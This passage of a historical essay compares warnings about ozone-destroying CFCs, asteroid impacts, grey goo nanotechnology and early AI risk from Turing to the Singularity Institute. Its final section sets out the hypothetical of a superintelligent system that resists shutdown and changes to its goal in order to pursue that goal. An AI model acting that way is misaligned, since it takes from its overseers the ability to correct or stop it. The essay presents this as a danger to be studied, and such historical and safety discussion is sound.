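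Manufacturers called the theory "purely speculative". This was fair in 1974, when nobody had measured CFCs in the stratosphere, the layer of air that holds most of the ozone. The chemist Harold Schiff, quoted in *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012), said the industry objected that there was no proof that CFCs got that high, that they split there, or that the chlorine then destroyed ozone. But scientists could check these points one at a time. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air, and the amount of CFC-11 at each height closely matched what Rowland and Molina had predicted the year before.

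Some of the attacks were personal. In 1977 the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. Organisers of professional meetings invited Rowland to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitations. According to the National Academy of Sciences (2024), much of the chemistry community was sceptical of his public campaigning. But Rowland was a respected chemist, which gave him an advantage over James McDonald, a scientist who had told Congress a few years earlier that supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer. McDonald also studied UFOs, and opponents easily used this against him, as Lambright recounts in *NASA and the Environment* (2005).

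Shoppers began turning away from CFC spray cans before the federal government acted. Americans' spray cans released 511 million pounds of CFCs in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Resources for the Future's *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout* attributes the early part of the decline to bad publicity. Worried shoppers could switch easily because pump sprays and cans that used other gases were already on sale.

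Officials were slower to act. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975, but the next month the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down a petition for a national ban because it found the evidence insufficient. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences broadly confirmed the theory. It estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy between 2% and 20% of the ozone, most likely about 7%. The loss so far was probably 0.5%, which nobody could detect because ozone levels naturally vary by up to 5% in either direction. The academy saw little harm in waiting two years for better measurements, since it calculated that the delay would change the loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of one per cent.

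Federal agencies nevertheless began to propose a phaseout within about a month, and in March 1978 they banned CFC propellants in all but "essential" sprays. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) credits the ban with cutting the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95%, and total US consumption by nearly half. So the United States acted on a predicted harm that nobody had yet observed. But it did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, because there was no ready substitute for them.

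### Shrinking estimates and a hole

The academy's estimate of the eventual loss then changed repeatedly. It rose from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5% a few years later, as Jacobs reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980), while a British government report expressed doubt that such figures meant much. The academy's estimate then fell to 5% to 9% in 1982 and 2% to 4% in 1984, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A reasonable person following these reports might have concluded that the danger was going away.

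The Reagan administration put further rules on hold, and by 1985 Americans were using more CFCs than before 1974, mostly in refrigeration, foams and solvents. In 1981 Donald Heath, a NASA researcher, told the EPA that satellites showed a 1% loss of ozone worldwide. The agency called this "mildly suggestive", and Heath dropped the matter for a while, though he still believed the loss was real. Even Robert Watson, who ran NASA's ozone research and took the threat seriously, agreed with industry in 1984 that more research should come before more bans. In March 1985 a group of countries signed a convention in Vienna that recognised the problem but set no limits on CFCs.

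Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica. In the 1960s the October average there had been 300 to 320 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone overhead. By 1984 it was below 200. Farman had distrusted his own instruments at first. NASA's satellites had recorded the same thing, but its scientists took the readings for errors because their models predicted a gradual loss. These experts found their own data too strange to believe, partly because the theory behind the original warning left out reactions involving clouds over the poles. Researchers proposed those reactions only in 1986.

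NASA then released satellite maps of a hole the size of the continental United States, and television news showed them repeatedly. In September 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, called for worldwide limits on production. By then it had a commercial reason. Pielke points out in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that in 1980 the company had patented a process for making the leading substitute, and that it saw a large market in replacements. Regulation would create that market, and the prospect of substitutes made it easier for governments to regulate.

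The United States opened the next round of negotiations by proposing a 95% cut, then retreated to 50% under pressure from some of its own senior officials. In September 1987, while scientists were still arguing over whether chemicals or weather had caused the ozone hole, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze production of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then required countries to halve it by 1998. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in March 1988, as the ratification statement that opens Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2019) records. Later amendments required a complete phaseout by 1996. The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s, and the ozone layer is expected to recover by about the middle of this century, according to Resources for the Future's *The successful international response to stratospheric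 ozone depletion*.

Pielke doubts that public pressure forced governments to act. In a US poll taken around the end of 1987, ozone ranked fourteenth on a list of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. The poll came after the treaty was signed, so some people may have thought governments were already dealing with the problem. Even so, there is little sign of a mass movement behind the treaty. Consumers' choices in 1975 seem to have mattered more than pressure from voters in 1987.

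### What both warnings had in their favour

Berg and his co-signers were insiders asking for limits on their own work. Rowland fits that description less well, since he was new to atmospheric chemistry and the manufacturers treated him as a crank. But he had a good reputation to draw on. The treaty also depended on officials such as Watson, who had brought 150 scientists from 11 countries into workshops to agree on the facts.

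Neither group had to persuade many people to change what they were doing. The NIH paid for most American gene splicing. Only five companies made bulk CFCs in the United States, and DuPont had over half of the country's capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell (1997). People warning about a machine that nobody has built could have both advantages, since some of them may be leading researchers in the field and, if the machine is expensive, few organisations will be able to build it.

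The danger from a machine that doesn't exist is much harder to test. Molina and Rowland were predicting the future, but they worked from gases already in the air and reaction rates chemists had measured in the laboratory. Biologists could feed weakened bacteria to animals and see what happened. Researchers can study only the machine's simpler predecessors, and a critic can always reply that the real one will be different.

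People who want to build a new kind of machine may also have no easy first step, because they would have to delay or give up the machine itself. Companies that gave up CFC propellants went on selling hair spray. Biologists did agree to a delay, but it covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months.

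## Asteroids and nanotechnology from 1980: ridicule overcome and ridicule that stuck

CFCs and spliced genes already existed when scientists warned about them, but two other warnings, from the 1980s, had less evidence behind them. One was that an asteroid might kill a quarter of humanity, although nothing of the kind had happened in recorded history. The other was that microscopic machines might copy themselves until they had consumed every living thing, although nobody had built such a machine. Both warnings sounded like science fiction, and people laughed at them. NASA now has an office for defending the planet against asteroids, but hardly any officials worry about the machines.

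Asteroids are a natural hazard, but the scientists who warned about them kept unusually good records of the ridicule they faced and how they responded to it. They called the laughter the "giggle factor".

### From the dinosaurs to the present day

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs. They had found a layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal rare on Earth but abundant in asteroids. According to Zaleski (2025), in *Inside NASA's Mission to Defend Earth From Deadly Asteroids*, some geologists blamed volcanoes instead, and the argument was ferocious. In the early 1990s researchers identified a 120-mile-wide crater of the right age buried under Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula, and most doubters accepted the asteroid explanation.

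If one asteroid had done this, another could too, but scientists were slow to say so. The astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in most of what followed, recorded it in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998). A Harvard astronomer had described the danger in 1941, and in the late 1960s an engineering class at MIT had worked out how to stop an asteroid, but nobody followed up on either. In 1981 a NASA workshop estimated how often dangerous impacts happen and discussed nuclear explosives as a defence, but its report was never published. Some people suspected that NASA had found the bombs too controversial. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had taken on too much work and never finished the report.

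In 1988 Chapman and David Morrison, a NASA scientist, submitted a paper on the present-day hazard from asteroids to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort the rational discussion they wanted about the dinosaurs. After an appeal they allowed a poster but no talk. The journal *Science* later rejected a longer paper without sending it to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994. So some of the first resistance came from scientists who already believed in impacts and were trying to keep a subject that had only recently become respectable from being associated with one that sounded silly.

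### The risk sum

The advocates could offer a calculation. Congress had asked NASA for a study, and in 1992 a committee under Morrison produced the Spaceguard Survey, a report named after a fictional project in an Arthur C. Clarke novel. Its chapter *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts* estimates an individual's risk by multiplying how often an impact happens by the share of people it would kill.

For the large impacts, the committee assumed one every 500,000 years that kills a quarter of the world's population, mostly by filling the upper atmosphere with dust and ruining harvests. That gives

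1/500,000 × 1/4 = 1/2,000,000

or a yearly chance of death of one in two million. For comparison it took a blast like the one that flattened 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest at Tunguska in 1908. One of these happens somewhere on Earth about every 300 years and could devastate 5,000 square kilometres, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the planet's surface. The last row of the table converts both risks into average deaths per year, for a world of about 5.4 billion people, as it was in 1992.

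| | Global catastrophe | Tunguska-sized blast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average interval | 500,000 years | 300 years |
| Average share of humanity killed | 1/4 | 1/100,000 |
| Yearly risk to one person | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Average deaths per year | about 2,700 | about 180 |

The rare event is about 15 times as dangerous as the common one. This was useful to the astronomers because the largest asteroids are also the easiest to find.

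The figure also allowed comparisons with more familiar risks. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, put the yearly risk before the search began at about one in a million, or perhaps a half or a third of that. He compared it with the risk from earthquakes and severe storms, or from one return trip on a commercial airliner. Ball's newspaper article *Beware bolts from the blue* reported that the paper in *Nature* rated the risk well above that from fireworks accidents, terrorist bombs or grizzly bears. A British task force compared asteroids with nuclear power. Its chairman, Harry Atkinson, thought governments would spend a lot of money if a power station carried a similar risk of accident, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall*.

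Astronomers can work out how often asteroids hit the Earth from craters on the Moon and counts of passing asteroids, and their estimates had changed little in decades. The death toll is much closer to a guess. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, thought the smallest asteroid able to cause a global catastrophe might be anywhere from just under one kilometre to just under four kilometres across. Nobody knew how well farming and trade would withstand an impact.

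Morrison also warned against taking literally the average of one impact death per million people each year. In almost every year impacts kill nobody, but a single one might kill a billion people. He thought such an average meant little to most people, and that they needed to know whether any particular asteroid was on its way. Astronomers could find that out by looking. If they find 90% of the large asteroids and none is on a collision course, the remaining risk from large asteroids falls to about a tenth of what it was. Few other dangers can be largely ruled out, or confirmed decades ahead, for the price of some telescopes.

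### Bombs, telescopes and a vice president

Congress was surprisingly receptive. Around 1990 Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staffers, and a society of aerospace engineers lobbied for a search. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, had an aide add two studies to NASA's 1990 budget legislation, one on finding asteroids and one on stopping them. The committee called the chances of an impact extremely small but the consequences so large that it was "only prudent" to assess the threat. Very few voters were probably asking for this, since only 25% of the public had heard of the hazard when the psychologist Paul Slovic polled them a few years later.

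The Spaceguard Survey, the study on finding asteroids, proposed six new telescopes that would find 90% of the threatening asteroids larger than a kilometre within 25 years. They would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. The study on stopping asteroids took place at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, in early 1992, and did the cause a good deal of harm. Edward Teller, by then the best-known champion of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, took a prominent part. Many of the weapons scientists had prepared plans for shooting down small rocks. Chapman and other astronomers tried to explain that such rocks burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. Other participants suggested using antimatter, and Teller wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a bomb.

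Reporters were curious because the organisers had kept them out. *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!" The Cold War had just ended, and it was natural to wonder whether bomb designers were looking for work. Sceptics also pointed out that the astronomers wanted telescopes. Chapman had his name taken off the Los Alamos report. The astronomer Carl Sagan accepted that impacts were dangerous, but worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

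Politicians who spoke up risked ridicule. When Vice President Dan Quayle, already a favourite of comedians, expressed concern about asteroids in a speech, columnists made fun of him. He is said to have been angry with the aide who had arranged it. NASA printed only a few copies of the two reports and issued no press release, and the research money it had advertised shrank from $1.5 million to less than $500,000. Chapman blamed the giggle factor and Teller's plans for some of this. Another reason was that Wesley Huntress, the official in charge, thought the search would compete for money with the basic science he preferred.

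### The comet that hit Jupiter

In July 1994 the pieces of a broken comet, Shoemaker-Levy 9, crashed into Jupiter over about a week. Astronomers had predicted the collision, so observers around the world had their telescopes ready, and people followed the pictures on the new World Wide Web. The impacts left black spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see from their gardens. Lindley Johnson, an Air Force officer who had published a paper on deflecting asteroids earlier that year, told Smithsonian magazine (*Defenders of the Planet*) that the collision made believers of many people who had been scoffing.

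This is the usual account of how asteroids became respectable, and it is partly right. Before the last fragment had hit, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker again led the committee, and its report was again late. By the time it came out in 1995, the excitement had faded and control of Congress had changed hands. The committee's plan would have cost about $60 million over ten years, much less than the 1992 plan, but NASA quietly passed the report to Congress and recommended against starting because of the budget.

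NASA did not adopt the goal until 1998, when it undertook to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. That March an astronomer had announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit in 2028, and others showed the next day that it would not. Two asteroid films were about to open, and at a House hearing in May members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the subject. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the decision. The comet clearly changed opinions, but it took four years to affect NASA's programme.

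Asteroid warnings still met with ridicule in 2003, when Stefan Michalowski, an official at the Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development, called the giggle factor "the biggest barrier we have" (Lyman's *'Giggle factor' is no laughing matter to scientists* (2003)). Yet the search for asteroids was already well under way. NASA told a hearing in October 2002 that it had found 619 of the roughly 1,000 large asteroids (House Committee on Science's *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2003)). At the same hearing, Morrison compared the search to fire insurance and said that ten years earlier there had been very little support outside the committee. The search cost NASA between $3 million and $4 million a year, which was low enough for Congress and NASA to go ahead despite the ridicule.

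NASA reached the 90% goal in 2011, about three years late. Congress had also told it in 2005 to look for asteroids at least 140 metres across, but never provided enough money for the search. Zaleski reports that about 14,000 of those are still undiscovered, along with some 50 larger than a kilometre.

### Chelyabinsk and a three per cent chance

On 15 February 2013 a rock about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring about 1,600 people and damaging thousands of buildings. Nobody detected it beforehand, because it approached from the direction of the Sun. Work at Los Alamos on deflecting asteroids had been modest but grew quickly after the explosion, according to Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*. The United Nations backed an International Asteroid Warning Network, and NASA set up a Planetary Defense Coordination Office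 under Johnson. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it in a $325 million test.

The new arrangements were soon put to use when telescopes spotted an asteroid about 60 metres wide, named 2024 YR4, in December 2024. It had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, somewhere along a strip that included Bogotá, Lagos and Mumbai, with about 500 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The International Asteroid Warning Network had agreed in advance to notify governments whenever the chance of such an impact passed 1%. On 29 January 2025 it sent out its first warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance at 1.3%.

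The figure rose to 3.1% in February and then fell sharply. Astronomers expected this, though it can look like a mistake followed by a correction. Suppose they know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long that includes the Earth. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide and takes up 1.3% of the line, so the chance of impact is 1.3%. Better observations might shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. The real calculation is more complicated, but ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) also describes the rise and fall as "an expected and understood pattern".

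By 23 February the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was 1 in 26,000, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4 IAWN Final Notification* (2025). A 4% chance that it would hit the Moon remained for another year, until images from the James Webb Space Telescope ruled it out. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the asteroid cannot hit Earth or the Moon for at least a century. Newspapers called it a city destroyer, but officials published the odds as they changed, and nobody seems to have lost much credibility when the danger went away. After the false alarm of 1998, by contrast, Chapman had found the press somewhat disenchanted with astronomers.

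### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, an engineer trained at MIT, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He proposed building "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would put other molecules together piece by piece. One assembler would be far too slow to make anything useful, so he imagined assemblers that first made copies of themselves. If each took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, there would be 36 doublings in ten hours, and one machine would have become

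2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

Drexler calculated that in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they didn't run out of raw materials long before.

Most of the book is about the benefits, such as cheap goods and cures for ageing. But Drexler also warned of the dirt-eating robots that Bostrom later put on his list of existential risks. They might outcompete bacteria, spread on the wind like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. He reported that people in the field called this the "gray goo problem". Drexler wanted responsible governments to develop the technology first and prepare defences. He didn't want to stop the research, because he thought somebody else would then do it first.

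For several years Eric Drexler was received no worse than the astronomers had been. In 1992, the year of the Spaceguard Survey, he testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. The Foresight Institute, which he had co-founded and whose circle later included some of the first people to warn about AI, drew up safety guidelines for nanotechnology. Like the Asilomar rules for weakened bacteria, the guidelines required any self-copying machine to depend on something it could not find in nature.

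The fear reached a wide public in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, which made him hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, and because small groups might use them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research into technologies that were too dangerous. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of tiny machines that kills people, followed in 2002.

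### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and money

Joy's timing was awkward for scientists. In January 2000 President Clinton had announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative, which soon had a budget of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Most of the researchers it funded were chemists, physicists and materials scientists who made coatings, particles and electronic components. They had benefited from the excitement about Drexler's vision, and many had begun to call their work nanotechnology. Now Joy, a prominent technologist, was warning that the same vision could end the world and asking people to stop pursuing it.

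The most important critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon and had campaigned for the Initiative. In *Scientific American* in September 2001 he asked how soon the world would see Drexler's robots, and answered "never". He began with their speed. Even a machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need

6 × 10²³ / 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

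or about 19 million years, to make an ounce or so of anything. Only self-copying machines could be useful, then, and Smalley thought these were impossible for two reasons. A chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the place where it happens, so a robot would need many fingers to control them, and the fingers, made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom would often cling to the finger and refuse to let go.

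Drexler and several colleagues replied that they had never proposed such fingers. They said that ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, already build proteins to order without fingers, and that an assembler would likewise hold whole molecules in position and let them react. Drexler and Smalley debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Smalley accepted the point about ribosomes but wrote that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, and that a machine relying on them could not make steel or silicon chips. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that they would guide reactive molecules together mechanically, and cited his 1992 technical book. Smalley told him he was living in a "pretend world" in which atoms went wherever a computer program sent them.

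Neither Smalley nor Drexler settled the debate. Smalley's demand for a specific chemistry was fair, because Drexler had calculations and designs but no working device. But Smalley's argument about water is weaker against grey goo than against Drexler's factories, because something that could copy itself in water and eat plants would not need to make steel. It would be more like a new microbe, and the question would be whether engineers could design one that outdid bacteria that have been competing for billions of years.

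Smalley also complained that the warning had frightened children. In the school students' essays he had read on nanotechnology, nearly half assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote. Two days after the exchange appeared, President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The law called for a study of whether molecules could be made to assemble themselves into useful materials, a process much closer to what chemists were already doing than to Drexler's machines.

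The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Wired* in 2004 that scientists had pushed Drexler aside to protect their funding, because if the dangerous kind of nanotechnology was impossible, nobody needed to regulate the rest. He was probably partly right. The scientists had a lot of money at stake, and Smalley had a company that made carbon nanotubes. But Smalley had given reasons that anyone could check, and his financial interest didn't make them wrong. Asteroid researchers had the opposite incentive, since more concern about impacts meant more telescopes. The scientists who felt threatened by that were other astronomers competing for a small grant programme.

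### Drexler steps back

In Britain, reports that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo made the subject even easier to laugh at. He later wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe in planet-eating robots. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology, and they reported in July 2004. They found that nobody knew how to make a self-copying machine of any size, and advised regulators to concentrate on more immediate problems, mainly the possibility that loose nanoparticles might harm people who breathed them in. They recommended treating these particles as new chemicals, even when the same substance was already familiar in larger pieces.

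Drexler had backed away from his grey goo warning a few weeks earlier. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing didn't need free-roaming machines. A desktop factory with its parts fixed in place could do the job, and could no more escape and multiply than a printer could. Somebody might still build a runaway replicator deliberately, but it would be difficult and of little use, and they considered new weapons and an arms race more serious dangers. Drexler told *Nature*, "I wish I had never used the term 'grey goo'." He still believed, contrary to Smalley, that assemblers were possible, but he had concluded that the accident he made famous was unlikely and distracted people from what he cared about.

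The change of mind was reasonable, but it left the warning without its best-known advocate. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's proposals and found that nobody could reliably predict what such machines would eventually be able to do. The committee suggested funding experiments, but little money followed.

Nobody is known to have built a self-copying assembler since. Chemists have made molecular motors, work that won a Nobel Prize in 2016, and researchers have folded DNA into boxes and simple walking devices. Some of these machines can join a few molecules in a chosen order. All of them depend on researchers to supply their parts and fuel, and none is close to getting these from its surroundings.

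### Evidence, or just being right?

The asteroid advocates could point to craters, a collision that anybody with a small telescope could see, and a population of objects they could count. Drexler had only an argument, which was a handicap when it came to estimating the risk. If grey goo had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everybody, it would be twice as dangerous as large asteroids on the Spaceguard figures. But nobody could say whether the right number was one in a million, a thousand times more or zero. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 how fast the machines could eat the biosphere. He found that they would give off so much heat that they would need about 20 months to do it without noticeably warming the climate. His result gives governments an estimate of how long they might have to respond, but not of how likely they are to need to.

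Even with better evidence, Joy would have had a harder time than the astronomers, because he was asking for more. He wanted scientists to abandon research that governments had just decided to fund, while the astronomers wanted only a few million dollars a year.

Another, simpler explanation is that the asteroid warning was correct and the grey goo warning was wrong, or at least far too early. Forty years after Drexler's book, ignoring grey goo has done no visible harm, and regulators who spent the time on nanoparticles probably chose well. The ridicule may have been a poor argument for a correct conclusion. It is harder to rule out that the warning was premature than that it was wrong. The reactions Szilard had in mind in 1934 would not have worked either, yet fission was discovered less than five years later. But a policy-maker who had treated grey goo as urgent in 1986 would still be waiting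 for the danger to appear.

Two cases aren't enough to separate these explanations, because true warnings tend to collect better evidence. A more recent case helps a little. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, and few of their colleagues ridiculed them. Nobody has made such a bacterium, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They argued that it might spread unchecked because immune systems and natural predators could fail to recognise it. That danger is fairly close to grey goo, and like Drexler, they had no accident to point to. But they could reason from known biology, and one of them, Kate Adamala, had stopped her own work towards a mirror cell.

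## The first people to warn about AI, 1951 to 2013

The first people to warn that machines might take control were eminent scientists, unlike Drexler, who was a young engineer with a new idea and easy for established chemists to dismiss. Newspapers and magazines reported some of the scientists' warnings, but almost nobody acted on them for half a century.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing had helped break German codes during the war and lay the foundations of computer science. In his BBC radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he suggested that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Most scientists then doubted that such machines would ever exist. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked on the codes with Turing, recalled a cliché of computing conferences that a computer does only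 what its programmers tell it, except when it goes wrong. He added that computers went wrong very often in those days but did nothing intelligent even then (Good, 1962).

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was much better known. His book *Cybernetics* (1948), on control and communication in animals and machines, had made him "a prophet who is listened to by shorthaired, hardheaded businessmen", according to Time's *Come the Revolution*. In 1949 the editor of *The New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming age of machines. Wiener wrote that people could be humble and live well with the machines' help, or "be arrogant and die". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* reports that the editor turned down two drafts, then asked for the first one back so that he could combine the two. Wiener refused, and the newspaper didn't print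 the essay.

Wiener's fullest warning was *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). After 10 to 20 hours of practice, a checkers (draughts) program at IBM had learned to beat the man who wrote it. Wiener took this as a sign that machines could escape their makers' control by being faster than people, without being cleverer in general. To stop a machine in time, somebody has to notice that it is doing the wrong thing, and a fast machine may have finished by then. In his example, a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. If people could not interfere once a machine had started, Wiener wrote, they had better make certain beforehand that its goal was what they really wanted and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

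Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Wiener had already said in his article that people should give up this belief. The reply also missed Wiener's point, because the bottle factory has no will of its own and ruins its owner by following his instructions exactly. Samuel never changed his mind, and in his notes for an edition of Wiener's works (Samuel, 1981) he described the later Wiener as having an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He pointed out that Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he expected them to remain very limited. But Samuel also said that those limits were now disappearing, which looks more like a reason to share Wiener's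 worry than to dismiss it.

The business press took the subject up and put it down again. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for *Fortune*, reported Samuel's guess that the chance of anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. The article put the cost of copying the brain at more than $1 quintillion, even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But it also gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, and at those prices the bill is

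10 billion × $0.05 + 10 billion × 100 × $0.01 = $10.5 billion,

which is about a hundred million times less, and less than half of what the United States spent on going to the Moon. Apparently nobody checked. Burck complained that another pair of scientists had drawn their warnings "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation", as anyone warning about a speculative technology risk has to do. He also took comfort from the warnings themselves, since people who had received them were unlikely to overlook the message.

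Good made the argument that later advocates quote most. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion". A computer pioneer had joked that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that doubling the cost might make the machine ultraintelligent.

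Good began his paper by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early, so it was hardly a warning. He called the machine the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good usually leave out the proviso. Good later changed his mind. In 1998, aged 82, he wrote a short autobiography to accompany an award, and said in it that "survival" should probably be "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good died.

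Eminence clearly wasn't enough to get these men heeded, but none of them had tried very hard to get anything done. Szilard had asked for $2,000 and the astronomers for telescopes, but Wiener only asked his readers to use their imaginations, and Good wanted the machine built. They were also warning about something decades away, at a time when the people who took intelligent machines most seriously were enthusiasts. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, and after several such failed predictions AI researchers became wary of anyone who talked about superhuman machines, whether hopefully or not.

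### Eight people and half a million dollars

The next people to take up the subject made it their full-time work. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was 20 and had taught himself instead of going to high school or university, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two donors. Futurists used "singularity" to mean the moment when machines would begin to improve themselves and the future would become impossible to predict. Yudkowsky wanted to bring it about as soon as he could. Within a few years he concluded that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity unless its makers solved some very hard problems first, and the institute began working on them.

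Nick Bostrom was the circle's main link with universities. His 2002 list of existential risks included a badly programmed superintelligence. In a 2003 paper he imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make paperclips, and which turned the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. From 2006 the Singularity Institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, where scientists, investors and futurists spoke about the future of technology.

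The institute was tiny. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed its staff in February 2011 and published the notes. They describe the work of eight people, besides some visiting fellows who got room and board. Four were full-time employees, of whom Yudkowsky was the best paid at about $80,000 a year. Three others got $1,500 a month plus room and board. Karnofsky (2011) recorded total costs of about $500,000 a year and income over the previous year of $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2009 the institute had taken in $631,794. A decade earlier, NASA's search for asteroids, which people thought of as a small programme, was spending at least six times as much.

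The institute did have a few impressive supporters. Jaan Tallinn, one of the founders of Skype, spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone who could refute its ideas. He couldn't find anyone, and became a donor. In a later conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he quoted the head of a Google team working on general AI, who had told a conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". But Karnofsky noticed that few of the many well-known people who spoke at the Summits endorsed the institute's aims.

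### An argument with nothing to show

The institute's case combined Good's intelligence explosion with Wiener's bottle factory. Suppose somebody builds an AI that is far better than people at planning, science and persuasion, perhaps because it has redesigned itself many times. Suppose also that its goal is slightly wrong. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) argues that such an error is likely because human values are complicated and nobody knows how to write them down. The goal "make as many bottles as possible", for example, leaves out nearly everything the factory's owner cares about.

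An ordinary owner would notice the bottles piling up and switch the factory off. A superintelligent factory could foresee this and would have a reason to stop him, because it would make fewer bottles if it were switched off. It would have the same reason to stop him from changing its goal. Almost any goal would give it these reasons, even if it didn't hate the owner or want to live, so its makers would have to get the goal right before they turned it on. The institute called an AI with a safe goal "Friendly".

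A member of the circle who came across Wiener's 1960 article wrote about it on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky had founded, and remarked on how closely it matched their own themes (*Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*). The argument had been available for decades, but the new advocates had partly had to rediscover it.

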